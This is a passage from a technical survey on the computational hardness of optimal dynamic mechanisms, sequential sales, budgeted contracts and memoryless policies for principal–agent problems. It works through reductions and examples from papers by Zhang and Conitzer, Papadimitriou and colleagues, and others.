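The example also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the principal sets $x_1$ to true, asks for the clause in the first round and uses the answer only in the second. An agent who cared only about the current round would have no reason to lie, and the principal would earn 1. Zhang and Conitzer conclude that the problem is hard only if the agent is patient *and* the horizon is long, since they have efficient algorithms for the other cases.

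### Adding payments

The proof covers mechanisms without payments. Zhang and Conitzer say that the case with payments and dynamic individual rationality is "essentially the same", but the construction needs a small change. The agent earns at least $n-1$ in total, so the principal could charge it 1 in every round except the last. The agent would still expect to gain at least zero from any point onward, and the principal would collect $n-1$ on top of $f^*$. With 40 variables, the principal could then get 40 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 39.875 if the best assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, and these values are far too close for a hardness proof.

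Multiplying the principal's values by a large number, while leaving the agent's unchanged, restores the gap. An agent that imitates a random clause sends the same reports as an honest agent, with the same probabilities, so it pays the same amount on average. Payments therefore can't make honesty more attractive than imitation, and the principal still satisfies the true clause with probability at most $f^*$. With 40 variables and a multiplier of 1,600, the principal gets at least 1,600 if the formula is satisfiable. If the best assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, the principal gets at most 1,400 from its actions and 40 from payments. A larger multiplier brings the ratio of these two bounds as close to 7/8 as desired.

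### Where the difficulty comes from

In the instances that prove the theorem, the best mechanism is a list of $n$ truth values that ignores the history, so the proof doesn't rely on the exponential size of a mechanism's table. With an honest agent, the process is an ordinary MDP that backward induction solves quickly. It becomes a blind MDP when the agent's interests are opposed to the designer's, so the difficulty is that of planning without observations.

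The value of an optimal policy can be hard to compute even when the policy itself is obvious. Gan and colleagues give the example of a principal who sees the state and can send signals to an agent who acts. If their interests are opposed, the agent ignores the signals, so sending none is optimal, but that policy's value can still be hard to compute.

In Zhang and Conitzer's instances, by contrast, the mechanism itself is hard to find. An honest agent is easy to simulate, so anyone who had a near-optimal mechanism could estimate its value by running it repeatedly. The best mechanism has a short description in every instance, but there is probably no fast way to find even a near-optimal one.

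These are worst cases, and losing all the agent's information often reduces the principal's payoff much less. Zhang and Conitzer also generated random processes in which the agent's values were exactly the negative of the principal's, and computed the best mechanisms without payments. With two states and two actions, the principal still got about 95% of what it would have got with an honest agent. In two-round processes with more states and actions, it got about 70%. The agent's reports are worthless when interests are exactly opposed, so these figures also measure how well a principal can do by planning without the agent's information. A principal that used the best policy for honest agents got only about 75% in the small processes and less than 20% in the largest.

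### Ruling out every constant factor

Zhang and Conitzer's instances can't give a stronger bound than 7/8. If every clause has three different variables, a principal who ignores the reports and tosses a coin in every round earns 7/8 on average. But the imitation argument doesn't depend on clauses, so it also applies to harder blind MDPs.

Any blind MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 can be turned into a mechanism design problem without payments by adding an agent who sees the state and earns 1 minus the principal's reward in each round. If the agent's reports are unrelated to the true state, any mechanism amounts to a possibly randomised blind plan, so it earns no more than the best fixed list of actions. The principal can earn that much by ignoring the reports, so the best mechanism has exactly the same value as the best blind plan.

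*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum for blind MDPs. Together with Zhang and Conitzer's paper, this implies that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the principal's best value. Zhang and Conitzer themselves state only the weaker 7/8 bound.

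Chaining copies of the process, as in the proof for blind MDPs, widens the gap. With ten copies of the four-clause example, which take 20 rounds, the principal earns 1 from an honest agent but at most (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056 from a strategic one.

The hardness proof compares satisfiable formulas with formulas whose best assignment satisfies about 7/8 of the clauses. Håstad's theorem implies that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. As the formula is copied, the optimum stays at 1 for satisfiable formulas, but for the others it falls below 1/2 after six copies and below 1/100 after 35. Because the total reward is never more than 1, this gap also rules out a useful additive guarantee.

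### A principal with its own observations

Blind planning is NP-complete, whereas planning with partial observations is PSPACE-complete. Gan and colleagues say that a principal can face the harder problem even if the agent sees the state and the principal only acts, but their argument establishes only NP-hardness. It again uses exactly opposed interests, and a principal who has no observations of its own and ignores the agent's reports faces a blind MDP.

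The argument does work if the principal, unlike Zhang and Conitzer's, has some information of its own. Suppose the company also receives noisy data about the research group's progress. If the group's interests are exactly opposed to the company's, the company should ignore the group's reports and plan using only its own data. Its problem is then a POMDP, and any POMDP can arise in this way. The principal's problem is therefore PSPACE-hard in Gan and colleagues' general model, where both parties may have private observations. The results for POMDPs also rule out any constant-factor approximation in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

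### Paying an agent of unknown type

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) studies a principal who sees the state and everything the agent does, but doesn't know what the agent wants. The agent has one of finitely many types, which determines how much it values each action in each state. In every round, the principal offers rewards for some actions. The agent takes the action with the highest immediate total of its own value and the offered reward, and the principal pays the reward for that action. The principal wants the agent to reach a target state with the highest possible probability, whatever its type. Among the ways to achieve this, it wants one that minimises the expected cost for the most expensive type.

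In one example, a retailer wants to sell four products to a customer of one of three types, who differ in which products they think belong together. The computed plan first discounts only product 1, which is not a priority for any type. It then offers the same discount on each of the other three products. The customer's choice reveals their type and determines the next discount.

Savas and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest plan is PSPACE-hard. Their reduction from QSAT follows the one for POMDPs, but the agent's unknown type takes the place of the hidden clause:

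1. There is one type of agent for each clause.
2. The process has two parallel tracks, one for "not yet satisfied" and one for "satisfied". The agent starts on the first, and the target is at the end of the second.
3. At each existential variable, the agent would rather stay where it is. The principal must pay it slightly more than 1 to move on, and sets the variable to true or false by choosing which of two actions to reward.
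4. At each universal variable, a fair coin chooses the value, and the principal sees the result.
5. After each variable, an agent on the first track can cross to the second. It strongly prefers to cross if the value satisfies its clause, and strongly prefers to stay if not.

For a formula with $n$ variables, the process has $6n+2$ states, and the question is whether the principal can achieve its goal at an expected cost of at most $n$.

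If the formula is true, the principal chooses its offers according to a winning strategy, adapting them to the coin tosses. The final assignment then satisfies every clause, so every type crosses at some point. The principal makes $n/2$ payments of at most 2 each and stays within its budget. While the agent remains on the first track, the principal knows that the values so far haven't satisfied the agent's clause, but it doesn't know which of the remaining clauses is the agent's, so it has to satisfy all of them. If the formula is false, every strategy fails for some type after some sequence of coin tosses, and the principal then has to pay an agent of that type to cross against its preference.

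Savas and colleagues set the strength of this preference at $n+1$, just above the budget, which is too low because the budget limits the *expected* cost. With 40 variables, 20 of them universal, the sequence that causes a failure may have a probability of only one in a million. Paying 41 in that case adds about 0.00004 to the expected cost. The other payments come to about 20, so the principal stays well within its budget of 40 even though the formula is false.

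The proof works if the preference is $(n+1)\,2^{n/2}$ instead, or about 43 million in this example. Every sequence of coin tosses has probability at least $2^{-n/2}$, so with this preference a single forced crossing adds at least $n+1$ to that type's expected cost. The larger number needs only about 20 more binary digits, so the reduction still takes polynomial time and the theorem still holds.

The problem becomes easier if the principal has less to learn or can't act on what it learns:

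- If each offer may depend only on the current state, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the principal knows the agent's type, it can find the best plan in polynomial time.
- If one type always needs at least as large a reward as any other type to take any given action, the principal can plan for that type alone, which also takes polynomial time.

The NP-complete version can still be hard to solve in practice. In another example, a ridesharing company pays a driver to cross a city of 54 regions. An exact solver ran out of memory after six hours, while a method that finds local optima took 26 minutes and produced offers that cost at most 1.52 times the optimum.

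The PSPACE-hardness of Savas and colleagues' model does not carry over to Zhang and Conitzer's, because the principal in Savas and colleagues' model can't ask the agent for its type. It can only make offers and watch what the agent does. The agent in this model cares only about the current round, so it would have no reason to lie if the principal could ask for its type and used the answer only in later rounds.

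### The exact complexity of the mechanism problem

For Zhang and Conitzer's model, the decision problem is whether some incentive-compatible mechanism gives the principal a value of at least $B$. Their reduction shows that this problem is NP-hard. They also give a linear programme that finds an optimal mechanism, but it has variables for every possible history, so solving it takes exponential time. This places the decision problem in EXPTIME. Neither Zhang and Conitzer nor Gan and colleagues determine its exact complexity class.

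The usual arguments for placing the problem in NP or PSPACE run into difficulties. Membership in NP requires a short, easily checked witness for every "yes" answer. A list of actions is such a witness when interests are exactly opposed, but in general a good mechanism may depend on the whole history, so it may be too long to serve as one. The depth-first search that puts POMDP planning in PSPACE does not work here either, because it settles each branch separately, and what the principal does after one report affects whether the agent would rather send another.

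Adapting the QSAT reduction to prove PSPACE-hardness would also require a new idea, because the principal would have to learn the results of the coin tosses from the agent without learning which clause the process drew. The agent's interests would have to be partly aligned with the principal's, since an agent with exactly opposed interests would conceal both and one with the same interests would reveal both.

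## Short horizons, short-sighted agents and deterministic rules

The instances that make optimal dynamic mechanisms hard to approximate have one round for every variable of a formula, so the horizon grows with the formula. When the horizon is fixed at, say, two or three rounds, Zhang and Conitzer find an optimal mechanism in polynomial time using a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

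### A linear programme over histories

The obvious unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(h,s,a)$ with which the mechanism takes action $a$ after history $h$ and report $s$. But the chance of granting a raise this year and extra holiday next year is a product of two such unknowns, so the programme would not be linear. Zhang and Conitzer instead use the overall probability $x(h,s,a)$ that, with an honest agent, history $h$ occurs, state $s$ follows and the mechanism takes action $a$. A second set of unknowns, $y(h,s)$, stands for the payment multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The principal then maximises

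$$\sum_{h,s}\Big[\sum_a v^P_t(s,a)\,x(h,s,a)+y(h,s)\Big].$$

Flow constraints tie these probabilities to the process:

$$\sum_a x(\emptyset,s,a)=P_0(s),\qquad \sum_{a'}x\big(h+(s,a),s',a'\big)=P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,x(h,s,a).$$

For example, if a history has probability 0.2 and leads to a certain state half the time, the probabilities of the actions in that state must add up to 0.1.

Let $u(h,s)$ be the agent's expected utility from that point onward under honest reporting, again multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. It is a weighted sum of the unknowns. Dynamic IR requires $u(h,s)\ge 0$ for every $(h,s)$, while overall IR requires only that the sum of $u$ over first-round states be at least zero. Setting every $y$ to zero rules out payments.

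The IC constraints compare an honest report of state $s$ with a false report of $s'$. After the lie, the mechanism acts as if the state were $s'$, but the agent's immediate value and the next state still depend on $s$:

$$u(h,s)\ \ge\ \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}\Big[\sum_a v^A_t(s,a)\,x(h,s',a)-y(h,s')+\sum_{a,s''}\frac{P_t(s''\mid s,a)}{P_t(s''\mid s',a)}\,u\big(h+(s',a),s''\big)\Big].$$

Here $P(s)$ and $P(s')$ are the probabilities of the two states given the last state and action in $h$. All the fractions come from the input, so the constraint is linear. But if $s''$ can never follow $s'$, the formula divides by zero. The flow constraints would also leave the mechanism's response undefined after a history that only a liar can produce. Zhang and Conitzer replace each zero probability with a one in the formula and the flow constraints, and leave the impossible histories out of the objective. The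 mechanism then has to specify a response to these histories, but they don't affect the principal's computed payoff.

In the two-year example of the company and its research group, let $x_G$ be the probability that first-year progress is good and the group gets a raise, and let $w_G$ be the probability that progress is good and the group gets extra holiday the year after. Define $x_B$ and $w_B$ the same way for bad progress. All four lie between 0 and ½. The group values either benefit at 1 whatever its progress, so the IC constraints require $x_G+w_G=x_B+w_B$. The company maximises $x_G+(\tfrac12-x_B)$. The solution is $x_G=w_B=\tfrac12$ and $x_B=w_G=0$, so the company gives a raise after a good report and extra holiday after a bad one, and gains 1.

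### Checking one lie at a time

With two states, two actions and three rounds, a mechanism has 42 entries. The agent can lie or tell the truth at each of the 42 corresponding points, so it has 2⁴² (over four trillion) reporting strategies. The programme needs only 42 constraints to rule out all the dishonest ones, because each constraint covers a single lie followed by truthful reports.

To see why this is enough, suppose the agent plans to lie in several rounds. The constraints hold after every history of reports that the mechanism can reach, true or false. So whatever the agent has reported before, it loses nothing by replacing its last lie with the truth and remaining truthful afterwards. The same argument then removes each earlier lie in turn. This works because the process is Markov, so the agent's prospects depend on the true current state and on what the principal has recorded, but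 not on earlier true states.

The number of unknowns grows roughly like $|S|^{T+1}|A|^T$, and the running time is polynomial in $|S|^T$, $|A|^T$ and the number of digits in the input. With ten states and five actions, a mechanism has 510 entries for two rounds, 25,510 for three and about 1.3 million for four. Doubling the number of states in the two-round problem increases the number of entries from 510 to only 2,020. The method is therefore practical for large problems with very few rounds.

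### Agents who ignore the future

A myopic agent cares only about the current round. The agent could also be a series of people who each stay for one round, as in a research group with high turnover. Promises and threats about later rounds don't affect a myopic agent's choices, so the principal has no reason to keep track of any it has made.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that an optimal mechanism for a myopic agent needs only the round, the current report, and the previous state and action. The previous state and action matter because they determine how likely each current state is. Suppose the group always wants a raise and the company can neither charge for it nor offer anything else. The company then has to make the same decision whether the group reports good or bad progress, so it should give the raise only if good progress is more likely than bad. That likelihood may depend on last year's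 progress and staffing. The company can trust last year's report because a myopic group had no reason to lie then to influence this year's decision.

The algorithm works backwards from the last round. For each round, previous state and previous action, it solves a one-round mechanism problem in which the principal's value for an action includes the expected value of all later rounds. There are $T|S||A|$ such problems, so the running time is linear in $T$. With 20 rounds, two states and two actions, the algorithm solves 80 small linear programmes, whereas the general programme has 733 billion entries to fill in.

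### Results on random processes

To see how much incentives matter in typical cases, Zhang and Conitzer generated random processes without payments. They drew the principal's value for each round, state and action uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the agent's value to

$$v^A=\eta\,v^P+(1-|\eta|)\,r,$$

where $r$ is another random number between 0 and 1. The interests of the two parties are identical when $\eta=1$, unrelated when $\eta=0$ and exactly opposed when $\eta=-1$. Transition probabilities were also random. Each reported figure is an average over ten runs, as a share of what the principal would get from an honest agent.

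With two states and two actions, the best mechanisms kept about 95% of this benchmark for all values of $\eta$. The best policy for honest agents kept 75% in these small processes when interests were opposed and about 85% when they were unrelated. In the largest two-round processes, it kept below 20% with opposed interests and about 50% with unrelated ones.

The agent's patience had little effect on how well the principal could do with the best mechanism, and the direction of the effect depended on $\eta$. When interests were strongly opposed, the principal did better against a myopic agent, which is easier to exploit. When $\eta$ was above about −0.25, it did better with a patient agent, so cooperation helped even when interests were mildly opposed. At $\eta=1$ a patient agent tells the truth, but a myopic one may still lie for a small immediate gain, even though it loses more later.

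The losses hardly grew with the horizon. This doesn't conflict with the hardness theorem, because any action in the random processes can lead to any state, whereas a single action in the hard instances can end all further earnings.

### Two items and no lotteries

The linear programme may return a mechanism that randomises. To forbid this, Zhang and Conitzer add a yes-or-no variable for each action after each history and allow only one "yes" per report. Commercial software can often solve such mixed-integer programmes, but Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown that the problem is hard in the worst case, even with a single round.

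Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the difficulty also arises in a simple sale. A seller offers one buyer an item today and another tomorrow. The buyer knows today's value but has only a probability distribution for tomorrow's, which may depend on today's value. Both parties know the joint distribution. The seller wants to maximise revenue with a deterministic mechanism under which an honest buyer never loses overall, whatever tomorrow's value is.

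The seller can quote both prices on the first day, after the buyer reports that day's value. If the second-day price also depended on the second-day report, the buyer would make whichever report gave the lowest price. So a mechanism is a list of price pairs, one for each possible first-day value.

The seller has to choose the pairs so that no buyer prefers another buyer's pair. Suppose tomorrow's item will be worth either 10 or nothing to each of two buyers, and the probability that it is worth 10 is ½ for the first buyer and ¼ for the second. Raising tomorrow's price from 4 to 8 costs the first buyer 2 on average and the second buyer 1. A discount of 1.50 today in exchange for the higher price would therefore attract only the second buyer.

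The NP-hardness proof is a reduction from Independent Set:

1. Each of the $n$ points in the network becomes a possible first-day value, and the values are spaced 1 apart.
2. For each value, two price pairs stand out. The better pair charges the full value today. The other charges slightly less today and more tomorrow, and earns less revenue.
3. If both buyers $i$ and $j$ (with $j>i$) get their better pairs, buyer $i$ can pay $j-i$ less today by claiming to be buyer $j$, but will face a higher price tomorrow. If the points are not linked, the higher price costs buyer $i$ exactly $j-i$ on average. If they are linked, it costs slightly less, so lying pays.
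4. One extra buyer type is far more common than all the others. The seller can't afford to lose revenue on this type, which would imitate the others if their prices were too low. This stops the seller from avoiding the conflict in step 3 by cutting prices.

The seller can therefore use the better pairs only for an independent set, which is a set of points with no links between them. Each point in the set adds the same expected revenue, so the maximum revenue determines the size of the largest independent set.

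The problem is *strongly* NP-hard, so it stays hard even if every number in the input is written in unary. The instances in the construction are still very artificial. Their highest price is more than 10¹³¹ times the next one, although this ratio stays bounded as the network grows.

Selling both items at once is easier, since a deterministic seller then needs at most one price for each item and one for the pair, and an algorithm can find the best prices in polynomial time. With sequential sales, every first-day value may need its own pair of prices. Papadimitriou and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms for two special cases, when the second-day value is independent of the first-day value and when there are only a few possible first-day values. With three first-day values and 100 second-day values, for instance, solving about a million linear programmes is enough.

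### How lotteries help

If the seller may randomise, the two-item problem becomes a small linear programme. Its unknowns are the probabilities of offering each price on each day, given the first-day report. The seller needs to consider only prices equal to a possible value, because a lottery between the two neighbouring values can replace any price in between without lowering revenue. With 100 possible values on each day, the programme has about 20,000 unknowns.

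For more stages and a fixed number of buyers, Papadimitriou and colleagues give a larger programme whose size is polynomial in the number of *types*. A type is a complete list of one buyer's values over all stages, so ten possible values in each of six stages give a million types. The input lists a probability for each type, so its size is exponential in the number of stages. The result is therefore consistent with the hardness of long-horizon mechanisms, where the input is a much shorter Markov description.

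Linking the two sales can raise revenue considerably, even when the values are independent. Suppose today's item is worth 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼ and so on up to 1,024, and is otherwise worthless. Tomorrow's item follows the same pattern up to 2¹⁰²⁴, so it is worth 1,024 on average. A seller who prices each item separately earns less than 2 on average from each, because doubling a price roughly halves the chance of a sale.

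Now suppose the seller charges the buyer the reported value $v$ for today's item and gives away tomorrow's item with probability $v/1024$. The chance of a free item is worth $v$ on average, which offsets today's price, so the buyer has no reason to lie. The seller earns the average value of today's item, which is 10. A deterministic seller can earn more than 8 by replacing the chance of a free item with a lower price tomorrow for buyers who report a higher value today.

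In another example, with $n$ possible first-day values, lotteries earn $n$ while no deterministic mechanism earns as much as 7. Buyers with higher first-day values rarely want the second-day item, but value it vastly more when they do. Any second-day price that a low-value buyer might pay is negligible to a high-value buyer, so the high-value buyer would claim to have a low value. A lottery avoids this because a 30% chance of a free item is worth 30% of its expected value to everyone. But gaps of this size require extreme distributions. For lotteries to earn ten times as much, $n$ must be 70, and the largest value in the construction has about 208,000 digits.

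### A seller who cannot commit

All of these mechanisms require the seller to commit today to what it will do tomorrow. Without that commitment, the seller will use what it learned today to set the most profitable price tomorrow.

This makes tomorrow's price easy to calculate, but Papadimitriou and colleagues show that the revelation principle fails and that the best mechanism can need several rounds of communication on the first day. In their example, the buyer has some early information about tomorrow's value and would benefit from sharing it credibly, so the seller can sell the opportunity to share it along with today's item. The buyer bids, the seller then holds a lottery whose odds depend on the bid, and the buyer reports the early information only after winning. If the buyer reported everything at the start, the seller would have the information even if the buyer lost the lottery, and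 could not promise to ignore it. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that three messages can be necessary and conjecture that the number has no upper limit.

### Contracts under a fixed budget

A spending limit can also make a short problem hard. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who approaches workers one at a time. The principal can't observe a worker's effort, so a contract specifies a payment for each possible outcome. Total payments must stay within the budget whatever the outcomes. After each outcome, the principal chooses the next worker and contract based on the money left.

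A principal can earn more by adapting contracts to earlier outcomes. In an example with three workers and a budget of 1, the first worker's outcome costs either half the budget or nothing. If it costs half, the principal promises the second worker ½ for either of two equally likely outcomes. If it costs nothing, the principal promises the second worker 1 for one outcome and nothing for the other, which leaves the whole budget for the third worker half the time. This plan earns 2 on average, whereas contracts fixed in advance earn at most 5/3.

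Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with two workers who each choose between working and shirking. The reduction is from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, which total 14, and the target is 8, the first worker's effort has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14. This effort costs the first worker 8/14 of the budget, and the second worker's effort costs the entire budget. Each worker's effort is worth 1 to the principal.

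Any payment to the first worker makes it impossible to hire the second, so for each outcome the principal should pay either the whole budget or nothing. Paying for the outcomes with probabilities 3/14 and 5/14 exactly covers the first worker's cost and leaves a 6/14 chance of hiring the second, for a total value of about 1.43. If the target were 7, the principal would have to pay for the same two outcomes, because no selection of the numbers adds up to 7. The value would still be about 1.43, below the 1.5 that an exact match would give. Computing the optimal value therefore determines whether some of the numbers add up to the target.

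These instances are hard only when the numbers are long. For 100 numbers that sum to one million, a table of reachable sums can answer the question in about 100 million steps. With 50-digit numbers the table would be far too large, but the values with and without an exact match might differ by only about 10⁻⁵⁰, which an approximation can ignore. Feldman and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time if the numbers of workers and actions are fixed. It sets target values a small percentage apart and records the smallest budget that achieves each one for each group of workers, building up from smaller groups to larger ones.

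When there are many possible actions and outcomes, finding an approximately optimal plan is hard even for two workers. The principal must deter many ways of shirking, and deterring each one requires paying for at least one outcome in a particular set. Paying for as few outcomes as possible maximizes the chance that the budget is still available for the next worker, but finding the smallest sufficient collection of outcomes is a covering problem that is NP-hard even to approximate. Feldman and colleagues prove that for $n$ workers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the optimum unless P = NP, and the principal can guarantee $1/n$ by hiring only the most valuable worker.

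### Rounds, choices and budgets compared

| Source of difficulty | Hard case | Guarantee possible in polynomial time | What allows an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds | One patient agent, with a horizon that grows with the input | No factor above 7/8 | A fixed horizon or a myopic agent |
| Indivisible choices | One buyer, two items, no lotteries | Unknown | Lotteries, or independent values |
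| A budget and long numbers | Two workers with two actions each and many outcomes | Any fixed percentage below the optimum | A fixed number of outcomes |
| A budget with many actions and outcomes | Two workers | Half the optimum | A fixed number of outcomes |

Zhang and Conitzer prove the 7/8 limit in the first row. Without payments, the hardness of blind MDPs also rules out smaller constant factors. The entry "unknown" is as of 2022, when Papadimitriou and colleagues noted that their proof does not rule out a constant-factor approximation.

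A remedy for one of these difficulties may not help with another. Lotteries make the two-item sale easy, but they don't help with long horizons, because the best mechanism in the hard instances is already a fixed list of actions. Rounding the numbers makes the two-action budget problem manageable, but it doesn't make the two-item sale manageable, at least for exact solutions, because that problem is hard even when the numbers have few digits. Payments in the budget problems can be any amount, but all-or-nothing choices still arise because even a small payment to one worker can make the next one unaffordable.

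## Whether a shorter policy can replace the table

With two states, two actions and 20 rounds, a history-dependent mechanism has about 733 billion entries, while a memoryless one has 40. A principal who can't store the larger table could use the smaller one instead, or publish a short program that computes each entry on demand. But a memoryless mechanism can give the principal a much lower payoff, and the best one is often harder to find than the best history-dependent one. Short programs exist for some of the hard problems but probably not for others.

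### What forgetting can cost

In the example with the company and its research group, forgetting the first-year report halved the company's gain. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, even with two rounds.

Suppose there are $n$ equally likely states and $n$ actions, and the state stays the same in both rounds. In the first round, the principal earns 1 if its action matches the state, and the agent earns 1 if it doesn't. In the second round, the principal earns nothing, and the agent earns 1 if the action matches the state.

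A principal with memory can ask for the state in the first round and play the matching action in both rounds. An honest agent then gets 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, while an agent who lies gets 1 and then 0. Both total 1, so the agent gains nothing by lying. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible, and the principal gets 1.

A memoryless principal sees only the second report in the second round, so it can't make the agent's second-round earnings depend on the first report. The agent must therefore have no reason to lie in the first round considered alone. Let $\pi(j,i)$ be the probability of action $i$ after the first report $j$. An agent in state $i$ wants to avoid action $i$, so honesty requires $\pi(i,i)\le\pi(j,i)$ for every $j$. Averaging over $j$ gives

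$$\frac1n\sum_i \pi(i,i)\ \le\ \frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\pi(j,i)=\frac1n,$$

because the probabilities after each report add up to 1. The left-hand side is what the principal earns. With 100 states, forgetting costs it 99% of the optimum.

Zhang and Conitzer's printed example for a patient agent differs from the one above and doesn't work. In their version, the second-round state is always the same, so the second round gives the agent a bonus that depends only on its first report. If $g(j)$ is the bonus after report $j$, honest reporting requires $\pi(i,i)-g(i)\le\pi(j,i)-g(j)$. Adding this up over all $i$ and $j$ cancels the bonuses, so no mechanism earns more than $1/n$, with or without memory. The theorem still holds because the version above, in which the state persists and the agent later wants a match, has the required gap.

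Their example for a myopic agent is sound. The state again persists, but the first round is worth nothing to either party. In the second round, the principal wants a match and the agent wants a mismatch. The principal asks for the state in the first round, when a myopic agent has no reason to lie, and uses the answer in the second. It earns 1, while a memoryless principal must rely on the second report and earns at most $1/n$.

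### Finding the best memoryless mechanism

Even if a principal accepts this loss, the best memoryless mechanism is hard to compute. Zhang and Conitzer prove that it is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of $7/8+\varepsilon$, whether the agent is patient or myopic.

For a patient agent, the same hardness proof also covers memoryless mechanisms. In the instances built from MAX-SAT, the best mechanism is a fixed list of actions, which is already memoryless. Forbidding memory therefore leaves the optimum unchanged and just as hard to approximate.

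For a myopic agent, Zhang and Conitzer keep the same process but give the agent a small reward whenever the principal sets a variable to true, regardless of the state. If one report made "true" more likely than another, the agent would always prefer to send it. An incentive-compatible memoryless mechanism must therefore use the same probability of "true" after every report in a given round. Some fixed assignment of true and false does at least as well as any list of these probabilities, so the principal's best value is again the largest share of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

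With memory, the same instances are trivial. The principal sets $x_1$ without using the agent's report, learns the clause from that report, and satisfies the clause with a later variable if $x_1$ has not already done so. If every clause contains some variable other than $x_1$, the principal always earns 1. It needs to remember only the previous round, because the agent reports its clause again in every round. Zhang and Conitzer's algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to the horizon when memory is allowed, but without memory the problem is hard even to approximate.

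### One contract for several histories

The same thing happens when a principal pays for results. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*. The principal can't see the agent's actions but sees the states that follow. In each round, a contract specifies a payment for each possible next state.

In their example, a worker has two tasks. Completing the first costs the worker 1/4 and earns the principal 1. In the second, full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds, while half-hearted effort costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2 to the principal. A payment $p$ for success induces full effort if

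$$p-\tfrac12\ \ge\ \tfrac12p-\tfrac18,$$

so the principal must pay at least 3/4, which leaves the worker a profit of 1/4.

A memoryless principal pays 1/4 for the first task and 3/4 for the second, and keeps 2 of the total 3. A principal with memory pays nothing for the first task but offers the second payment only to a worker who completed it. The worker's profit on the second task exactly covers the cost of the first, so the worker does both and the principal keeps 2.25. Bollini and colleagues note that memoryless contracts are enough in models where the principal cannot commit to withholding payment in this way.

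They also prove that, for some constant $\delta>0$, finding a memoryless policy worth at least $1-\delta$ of the best memoryless one is NP-hard. The reduction starts from a network in which each point has at most three links:

1. Nine times in ten, the worker starts at a random link and can move to the point at either end, at a cost of 1/4. Otherwise, the process takes the worker to a random point at no cost.
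2. At each point, the worker faces the second task from the example, except that success is worth 1 to the principal.
3. A payment of 3/4 induces full effort and leaves a profit of 1/4. A payment of 1/4 induces half-hearted effort and leaves no profit.

A worker at a link will move without further payment only if one of the link's two endpoints pays 3/4. For workers who start at a point, the principal would rather pay 1/4, because it then nets 3/8 from the task instead of 1/4. A memoryless contract must offer the same payment at a point to workers who start there and workers who move there from a link. The principal therefore wants as few points as possible to pay 3/4, but every link must have at least one such endpoint. A set of points that includes an endpoint of every link is called a vertex cover, and finding even an approximately smallest one is NP-hard.

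A principal with memory can avoid the conflict by paying 3/4 to workers who arrived from a link and 1/4 to the others. Bollini and colleagues give a general polynomial-time algorithm for finding near-optimal history-dependent contracts.

### Advice to an agent who plans ahead

In persuasion problems, the principal has the information and the agent acts. For example, a navigation app has traffic data and recommends a road to a driver, who decides which one to take. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers an infinite horizon with discounting. Both parties see the state, but only the principal sees a random parameter that is drawn anew in every round. Under a stationary signalling strategy, the principal chooses the signal based only on the current state and parameter.

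In one example, the agent can move from a first state to a second by either of two actions. A coin toss that only the principal sees determines which action earns the agent 1 and which loses it 1. The principal also earns 1 if the agent chooses correctly, but it cares more about getting the agent to continue from the second state to a third. Rewards lose half their value each round. If the principal always tells the agent the correct action, the agent keeps returning to the first state to earn the reward again, and the principal earns only 4/3.

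A stationary principal can make returning less attractive by giving worse advice. If the advice is right only 55% of the time, the agent moves on and the principal earns 5.55. A principal who remembers one round can instead give perfect advice and threaten to stop if the agent turns back. The agent then moves on, and the principal earns 6.

The best stationary strategy is hard even to approximate. Let $\lambda$ be the number of states in which the parameter is uncertain. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a fraction $1/\lambda^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. This also rules out guaranteeing any constant fraction, since the bound falls below every constant as $\lambda$ grows. The proof is a reduction from Independent Set, and the result holds even if the parameter has only two values.

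Allowing the principal to remember the last $k$ rounds, for any fixed $k$, doesn't make the optimum easier to approximate. But Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a threat-based strategy that needs only one round of memory and earns as much as the principal could get from an agent who never expects further advice. For a myopic agent, the best stationary strategy is optimal overall and takes polynomial time to compute. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) proves that memoryless signalling is not optimal in general against far-sighted agents.

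### Memoryless planning in POMDPs

Without an agent, forbidding memory can make the problem easier. Bovy and colleagues explain that deciding whether some memoryless policy for a POMDP reaches a given value is NP-complete, while the same problem for history-dependent policies is PSPACE-complete. The memoryless problem is in NP because at least one of the best memoryless policies is always deterministic. With ten observations and 20 rounds, such a policy is a table of 200 entries, and an algorithm can check it by computing the probability of each state round by round. The problem is NP-hard because it includes blind MDPs, where the planner has no observations to remember.

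The same holds for a finite-state controller, which has a limited set of memory states and updates its memory after each observation. Treating the memory as part of the process's state turns the controller into a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP. Restricting memory lowers the complexity but can also reduce the reward. In the three-round tiger problem, for example, the best memoryless policy loses 3, while the best policy overall earns 2.72.

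The answer changes when the planner wants the best guarantee across several possible models. Suppose a planner who observes nothing chooses action $a$ or $b$ in each of two rounds. The first model gives a reward of 1 if the planner chooses $a$ twice, the second if it chooses $b$ in the first round, and the third if it chooses $b$ in the second round. A planner with memory can toss a coin at the start and play either "$a$, $a$" or "$b$, $b$", so its average reward is ½ in every model.

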